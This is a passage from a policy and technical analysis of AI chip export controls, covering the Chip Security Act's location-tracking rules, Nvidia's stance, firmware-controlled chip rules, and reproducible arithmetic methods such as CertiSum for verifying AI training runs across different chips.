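- other methods that the department considers reliable enough.

Under this version, the law itself would not require location tracking, but the Commerce Department could. *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters article in The Standard, said the bill would make chipmakers track their chips' location, which fits the original bill better. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland described the requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which is closer to the June text.

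The June version does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or any location feature that needs physical changes to a chip. This is weaker than a prohibition, and another clause preserves the department's existing enforcement powers. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, claims in *The Chip Security Act* that the Act forbids kill switches, but the June text doesn't support this.

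The timetable favours software. If Congress enacted the June version in December 2026, the department would have to issue its final rule by December 2027, using techniques already feasible at enactment. No new circuit could reach customers that soon. By December 2028, the department would have to review possible improvements, and it could require them up to two years after finishing the review. A chip designer would need slightly more than two years, so it might have to start before knowing what the government would require.

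The requirement would apply only to exports and transfers abroad, not to chips in the United States, and only to products designed or marketed for data centres. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have connected large numbers of gaming chips to train AI, against Nvidia's terms. The department could waive the requirement if it put American companies at an undue disadvantage and foreign chips were widely available without such a mechanism.

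The Senate's version of the defence bill included the Act by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 4 December, Eastland reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the final bill with minimal changes. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The final wording may still differ from the June version in important ways, such as whether inspections remain an alternative to tracking.

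### The dispute over built-in controls

Supporters want verification features in place early because chips take so long to change. O'Gara and colleagues argue that researchers must start work on a mechanism before a policy needs it. They want governments and companies to have tools they can later choose whether to use. They also expect chip companies to benefit somewhat, since a government that could see where chips were might allow sales to more countries. Huizenga's amendment includes a modest version of this bargain, a request that the Commerce Department recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms.

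Nvidia's public and private positions seem to have differed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed computer chips and co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relayed his account and noted that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm it. The requirement Nvidia announced on 30 November is better evidence that tracking is feasible, at least when customers cooperate, but it doesn't show that tracking would catch customers who don't.

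Nvidia made the move under heavy political pressure. US authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, over suspected smuggling, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to testify before Congress. A lawmaker who questioned Huang wrote that Huang had softened his opposition to laws against chip diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia made a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party*.

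Nvidia objects more strongly to anything that could disable a chip. Its slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware", comes from a 2025 statement in which it cited the Clipper chip as a warning. The security argument is sound for expiring licences and off-switches, because an attacker who obtained the issuer's key or broke into its systems could disable a very large number of chips at once. The argument is much weaker for delay checks, which only require a chip to sign a number. An attacker who interfered with these checks could make a chip look missing but couldn't shut it down.

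In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he would seek rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act includes only the tracking rules, but Infobae reported that Foster plans to propose the licensing rules in 2027. Critics therefore have some reason to see location checks as a first step towards stronger controls.

In July 2025, before any law required tracking features in AI chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, the chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for such features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence of one. But a Chinese buyer can't easily inspect a finished chip for hidden functions, so even a false suspicion can reduce sales. The regulator may also have had other motives,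 since China wants its companies to buy domestic chips. A legal requirement for tracking would make Nvidia's denials harder to believe abroad, even if the feature did only what the law described.

### Privacy and abuse

How much a location check reveals depends on its design. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that a delay check can protect privacy because the chip doesn't have to send any data about its work. That is true of the basic method, but Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects far more, including how busy each chip is, how much power it uses and how it communicates with other chips. Such data could help a rival or a government guess when a company is training a large model. Nvidia has published the program's code so that customers can inspect what it sends, but they still have to trust Nvidia with the data.

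A government's record of chips could also become sensitive. Huizenga's amendment would let the Commerce Department keep a list of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user. The list would be useful for export control, but a spy or saboteur could also use it to find the world's largest AI data centres.

Controls that can stop a chip could also be misused. A government could refuse licences to a political opponent, or threaten to cut off an allied country during a trade dispute. O’Gara and colleagues warn that badly designed mechanisms could increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity, and they want rules on who may see and act on the information collected. Those rules would have to come from law, because the chip can check whether a signature is valid but not whether the issuer had a good reason to give or withhold it.

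### Which features would last without a law

Attestation and confidential computing are the safety features most likely to last. Cloud customers benefit from them directly, and their software and contracts can come to depend on both. The high price of AI chips also gives chip makers a reason to keep these features. Suppose, with invented figures, that security circuits add $10 to the cost of a $30,000 chip. If one buyer in a thousand refused to buy a chip without them, leaving them out would save $10 per chip but lose an average of $30 in revenue. Losing the same share of buyers would have cost Intel very little when it removed SGX from its PC processors, which are much cheaper. If a better method of confidential computing appeared, a chip maker could support both the old and new methods for a few years while customers switched, so the feature could outlast any one version of it.

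Location checks are less likely to last. They offer chip owners some benefit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its own AI chips to protect them from theft. But owners don't need to share the results with a government to get that benefit. Checks that do share results with a government would last mainly because Nvidia or the law required them.

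Nvidia's partner programme resembles the CSS licence for DVD players. In both cases, a company accepts a restriction to get something it wants more. The arrangement works while Nvidia's chips are scarce and much better than the alternatives. If customers could easily buy equally good chips without tracking, Nvidia would have a commercial reason to drop the condition. Insurers, lenders and customers might also begin to ask for proof of location, which would keep the feature in use for longer, but there is little sign of that so far.

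Expiring licences, cluster limits and off-switches would probably need a legal mandate, because buyers gain little from them and may avoid them. In the same invented example, if one buyer in a hundred chose another supplier because of an off-switch, the chip maker would lose $300 per chip on top of the cost of the circuits. A mandate that applied only to American companies would also help foreign competitors, which is the situation Huizenga's waiver is meant for. So a mandate might not last if Chinese chips became good enough.

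O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip makers could use some of these controls to enforce their own terms of service, for example by preventing customers from using cheap gaming chips in data centres. A company that earned money this way would keep the controls even if the government lost interest, but they might do nothing for safety.

An international agreement on AI could build support for FlexHEG, because countries that used it to verify the agreement would each want the others' chips to keep it. Until an agreement exists, chip makers have little reason to pay for the extra processor and enclosure. If governments wait for the hardware before they negotiate, neither the hardware nor the agreement may arrive, much as publishers and chip makers waited for each other to adopt the AV1 video format.

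### Who can change the rules

A rule fixed in a chip's circuits is hard to remove, but nobody can correct it, as the Clipper chip showed. For example, a cap of 1,000 connected chips might be sensible when the chips go on sale but pointless five years later, when 250 newer chips could do the same work. FlexHEG avoids this problem by making the processor and the enclosure permanent and leaving the rules to software.

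When firmware sets a chip's safety rules, whoever can sign an update controls those rules. A customer might buy chips that only report their location and later receive firmware that also demands a licence. A promise that current software can't disable a chip doesn't cover future versions, which could do so unless the chip lacks any means of enforcing a shutdown. A new government or a new owner of the chip company could also remove a safety rule as quickly as add one.

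Several parties could share the power to sign updates. If an update needed signatures from three of five parties, no company or government could change the rules alone, and any three could still fix an urgent fault. Requiring all five would protect each party from unwanted changes, but it would also let any one of them block a necessary repair. Countries that distrust one another would probably want to require all five, although this would bring back much of the rigidity that updates were supposed to avoid.

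Owners can normally resist an unwelcome firmware update by not installing it. A licence issuer could overcome this by renewing a chip's licence only if attestation showed that the chip was running the latest firmware, so an owner who refused the update would lose the use of the chip. Designers also commonly make chips reject older firmware to stop attackers from restoring a version with known faults. This would also stop an owner who had installed the update from restoring the old rules.

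In such a system, the update procedure and its signing keys could stay in place for the life of the chips while the rules changed many times. A safety rule in firmware could disappear from every chip within months, much faster than Intel removed SGX from new processors. The rule would last only if the people with the keys wanted to keep it, or if a law or treaty required them to.

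## Checking AI computations across different chips

An AI chip's attestation identifies the chip and its firmware, but not the calculation the chip performed. O'Gara and colleagues want outsiders to be able to check developers' claims about the calculation, such as how much computation a training run used or which data went into it. Without such checks, each company or country may suspect its rivals of breaking an agreement and break it too.

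An inspector can check a developer's claim by repeating part of the work. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and gives the inspector a fingerprint of each one. The inspector picks a step at random, repeats it from the checkpoint before it and compares the result with the checkpoint after it. If the developer falsified one step in a hundred, an inspector who repeats 300 random steps has a 95% chance of picking at least one falsified step. In a run of 100,000 steps, those 300 steps are 0.3% of the work.

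Checking an AI computation by running it again and comparing the results is easy if repeating it correctly gives exactly the same numbers. A different kind of chip usually gives different numbers, even when both chips use the same number format.

### Why the order of addition matters

FP32 has 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, which is 2²⁴, but not 16,777,217. Adding 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 therefore gives two different answers:

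- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, because the first sum rounds back to 16,777,216.
- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

Both answers follow IEEE 754. An AI chip may add thousands of products for a single output, and it splits them among many units that work at the same time. The order of addition depends on the chip, the kernel, the number of chips and how many requests a server processes together.

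The width of the adder can also change the result. Matrix units typically line up several products and add them in one step, keeping a limited number of bits. When adding 16,777,216, 1 and 1 this way, a unit that keeps 24 bits drops both ones, while a unit that keeps 25 bits gets 16,777,218, which FP32 can store. According to *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026), experiments found widths of 24, 25 and 26 bits in Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100. Researchers had to infer these widths from the chips' outputs because no documentation described them.

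### What the MX specification requires

A number format fixes how a chip stores values, but not necessarily how it adds them. In the *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, Darvish Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023) use "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations:

| Matter | Status |
|---|---|
| How a supported format encodes its values | Required |
| Rounding to the nearest value when converting to a format | Required as an option |
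| The usual rule for choosing a block's scale | Recommended |
| The formula for multiplying two blocks and adding the products | Required |
| An FP32 result when adding up several blocks | Recommended |
| Precision and order of addition inside a block | The chip maker's choice |

Compliant chips can therefore give different results even when they start from exactly the same MXFP4 numbers.

Chip makers may find it easier to agree on formats than on operations. Khronos Group's *SPV_EXT_ocp_microscaling_types* (2026) adds the MX data types to a shared language for graphics chips. Its contributors, from Arm, AMD, Nvidia, Google and Imagination, agreed that matrix operations would also be valuable, but put off adding them because there were several possible approaches. This is only weak evidence, because the unsettled questions may have been about programming rather than rounding.

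### Getting the same answer twice

*OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes determinism, where the same machine repeats its own results, from bitwise reproducibility, where different machines agree on every bit. Most recent work aims at determinism. Even that takes some effort, because a server's kernels may split their sums differently when it handles more requests at once, so its answer to one question can depend on how many others it is handling. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which the accuracy of a model with 7 billion weights varied by up to nine percentage points with the number of requests, the number of chips and the chip generation.

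Developers can prevent this by fixing the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab did so in 2025 with kernels that give the same answer regardless of how many requests the server combines. DeepSeek went further with DeepSeek-V4, replacing Nvidia's matrix library, cuBLAS, with its own and making both training and inference deterministic. Yang and colleagues relay a report that DeepSeek's matrix multiplication is at least as fast as a standard method in most major cases.

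Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, collected the reported costs of several systems. In this selection, TBIK is a set of inference kernels, Megatron Core is Nvidia's training software, and CertiSum is the team's own system:

| System | What can change without affecting the result | Time compared with ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | Nothing, the setup must stay the same | 1.02 times |
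| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | Number of requests | 1.6–2.1 times |
| TBIK | Number of requests, and of chips sharing a layer | 1.22–1.63 times |
| *OPEN-1B* | Kind of chip | 5.2–6.8 times |
| CertiSum | All of these | 1.12–1.61 times |

The systems use different models, formats and baselines, so their overheads are only roughly comparable. For example, Yang and colleagues put the overhead of Thinking Machines Lab's kernels at about 20%, but they count only matrix multiplication.

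*OPEN-1B* shows that bitwise reproducibility is possible on very different machines. The accompanying software can repeat any step of the model's training on Nvidia chips, ordinary Intel-style or ARM processors, or Apple's chips. But training this way takes five times as long, which few companies would accept.

### How CertiSum avoids rounding

CertiSum, released in November 2026, makes MXFP4 training give identical results on AMD and Nvidia chips. It checks whether a sum needed any rounding, because a sum that needed none gives the same answer in any order. It doesn't fix the order of addition, since chips that round differently would still give different results.

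1. Every 4-bit value in MXFP4 is a multiple of 0.5, and every scale is a power of two. CertiSum can therefore treat all the numbers in a row as whole numbers of one small unit.
2. If the sizes of all the products, ignoring their signs, add up to less than 2²⁴ units, every partial sum fits into FP32 exactly.
3. Adding up those sizes for every output would be slow. CertiSum instead records each row's largest number and total size when it quantizes the row. The largest number in one row times the total of the other can't be smaller than the sum of the products' sizes, so if it is below 2²⁴, the chip's ordinary result is exact.
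4. If this quick test fails, CertiSum can try tighter tests that take longer.
5. If those fail too, it recalculates the output exactly, for example in shorter pieces or with very long integers.
6. When several chips share a sum, CertiSum combines their parts without rounding them first.

For example, with a scale of 1, the rows 6, −3, 0.5 and 2, 1, 4 become 12, −6, 1 and 4, 2, 8 in units of 0.5. The absolute values of the products are 48, 12 and 8, which add up to 68. The quick test multiplies the largest number in the second row, 8, by the sum of the absolute values in the first row, 19, and gets 152. Both 68 and 152 are far below 16.8 million.

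If all blocks have the same scale, no product can exceed 12 × 12 = 144 units, so a sum of up to 116,508 products is always exact. If the scales differ, the sum can be inexact. For example, if one block's scale is 64 times the smallest scale in both rows, its 32 products alone could add up to 18.9 million units. But over 200 steps of training Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba, on educational web pages, 99.2% of matrix multiplication outputs needed no more than 24 bits.

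Rhyner and colleagues trained this model on AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's GB200, using one chip and then four. The losses at all 200 steps and the final weights matched exactly. With AMD's and Nvidia's own matrix libraries, the losses differed from the start, typically by about 1% and at worst by 20%. In another test, on AMD chips alone, CertiSum's results stayed the same when the team changed the number of chips and the division of work during training.

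CertiSum took 12–61% longer per step than a similar MXFP4 system that allows rounding on large inputs, and 15–77% longer on small ones. It was still up to 1.24 times as fast as BF16 training on large inputs, but slower than BF16 on some small ones. Training on source code instead of web pages added 16–22% to CertiSum's time. Much of the extra time comes from calculations, including attention, for which CertiSum skips the quick test and uses slower exact kernels. These kernels handled 46–68% of the matrix arithmetic in a training step.

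The evidence is limited. The runs were short and used at most four chips, and the team measured speed only on AMD chips. The comparison between chipmakers covered one model and did not split any sum across chips. CertiSum also relies on each chip's adder keeping at least 24 digits, which someone has to test for every kernel. Functions outside matrix multiplication also need shared definitions, and the team used common lookup tables for some.

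The biggest limitation for an inspector is that CertiSum can't reproduce a run already completed with ordinary kernels, so the developer has to use it from the start.

### Accepting small differences

An inspector could instead accept a rerun whose results are close enough to the original. This avoids slowing down the original work, but someone has to set the tolerance. It has to be wide enough to allow for normal differences between chips, so a cheat can hide any change smaller than the tolerance. Rhyner and colleagues point to the same problem in ordinary software testing, where tolerances could let many incorrect kernels pass. They also warn that an audit without exact results could miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained into a model.

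Comparing the text of a model's answers is a poor test. Rhyner and colleagues asked a model 32 questions, first one at a time on one chip and then in groups of four on four chips. This table shows how many answers stayed the same:

| Method | Identical answers |
|---|---|
| CertiSum | 32 of 32 |
| BF16 in deterministic mode | 25 of 32 |
| Ordinary MXFP4 | 0 of 32 |

An inspector who required identical text would have rejected 22% of the honest BF16 answers and all of the ordinary MXFP4 ones. The sample is small, but it shows that exact comparison can be misleading when the arithmetic isn't reproducible. One different word changes the input for every later word, so a tiny difference can produce a completely different ending. A fairer test gives the model the recorded text and compares its prediction for each next word separately.

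Low-precision formats probably make tolerances harder to set. In one test, splitting a model across four chips instead of two changed 18 times as many of its predictions in MXFP4 as in BF16. This is probably because coarse rounding magnifies small differences. In E2M1, for example, 2.49 rounds to 2 and 2.51 rounds to 3.

Checking many results against a tolerance also produces false alarms. If one honest result in a thousand falls outside the tolerance, an inspector who checks 10,000 results should expect about ten alarms even if nobody cheated. The inspector therefore has to know the normal false-alarm rate for that pair of chips before accusing anyone. When results should match exactly, a single confirmed mismatch shows that something went wrong, although the cause could be a hardware fault rather than cheating.

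### Whose arithmetic inspectors would follow

If an agreement accepted only results that matched cuBLAS on Nvidia's chips, inspectors would need the same chips and the same version of the library. They might also need the same driver, since Yang and colleagues warn that driver updates can change the results. If Nvidia changed its adders again, inspectors would have to keep old chips to check old models. A country that couldn't import the chips would be unable to run its own checks.

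Outsiders can reduce this dependence by working out the arithmetic from a chip's behaviour. Yang and colleagues, at Georgia Tech and Meta, did this to rebuild cuBLAS's matrix multiplication for three number formats. Their version matched cuBLAS bit for bit on the GB300, GB200 and H100, except where cuBLAS had a bug. It replaces Nvidia's closed library but still runs on Nvidia's chips. Software models like those in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* can imitate a matrix unit on another computer, though far more slowly. Each new design needs a new investigation. Chip makers could save outsiders this work by publishing the details, as Graphcore does for how its AI chips align, truncate and add products.

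A published rule that every chip had to follow would let inspectors use any maker's chips, but its effect on later designs would depend on what it specified. A rule based on the V100's 24-bit adder would have ruled out the wider adders of the A100 and H100. A rule that the result must equal the exact sum, rounded once, would let designers add in any order. Guaranteeing that result could take a lot of circuitry, though, since Rhyner and colleagues' exact method allows for sums of up to 541 bits with the most extreme MXFP4 scales.

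The IEEE's P3109 group has drafted a rule of the second kind. In *Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning*, Fitzgibbon, Wintersteiger and Sarnoff (2026) explain that the draft defines operations on real numbers, where there is no rounding error. IEEE's *Interim Report on Binary Floating-point Formats for Machine Learning* (2026) applies this to blocks. A chip that multiplies two blocks must return the exact sum of the products, rounded once. A maker may offer an approximate version, but must give it another name and declare its largest error.

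Inspectors could use such declarations to set a tolerance without guessing. The draft measures error by counting the values the format can represent between the two answers. This works badly when large numbers cancel. In the example with 16,777,216, the exact answer is 1, and a chip that returned 0 would be off by about a billion FP32 values. The draft lets makers declare separate errors for different sets of inputs, which would help.

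P3109's rule would not be enough for verification on its own. The draft's stated purpose is to make machine-learning systems work together, and a chip can conform to it without offering the block operation. The operation also covers only one pair of blocks, while a sum of 4,096 products in MXFP4 has 128 pairs, so software would still need a rule for combining the 128 results. The idea of reproducible addition is older than P3109. *Potential Directions for Moving IEEE 754 Forward* (Riedy, 2020) listed reproducible adders among the options for IEEE 754 and reported a method half as fast as ordinary addition.

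CertiSum makes a hardware rule less urgent, because an agreement could require exact results from software on chips that companies already own. The agreement would still favour some designs, since chips with adders narrower than 24 digits would need slower methods. NVFP4 would also be harder to support than MXFP4. Its finer scales allow products of up to 32,400 units even when the scales have equal exponents, so the guarantee would cover only 517 products, compared with 116,508 for MXFP4. Rhyner and colleagues think their approach could work for NVFP4, but the format would need its own tests and kernels.

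Developers have their own reasons to want repeatable results, which make faults easier to find and keep training software consistent with the software that runs the model. But a company that uses one maker's chips gets most of these benefits from determinism alone, which slows Nvidia's training software by about 2%. It has much less reason to seek results that a competitor's chip can reproduce, unless a customer or an agreement requires them.
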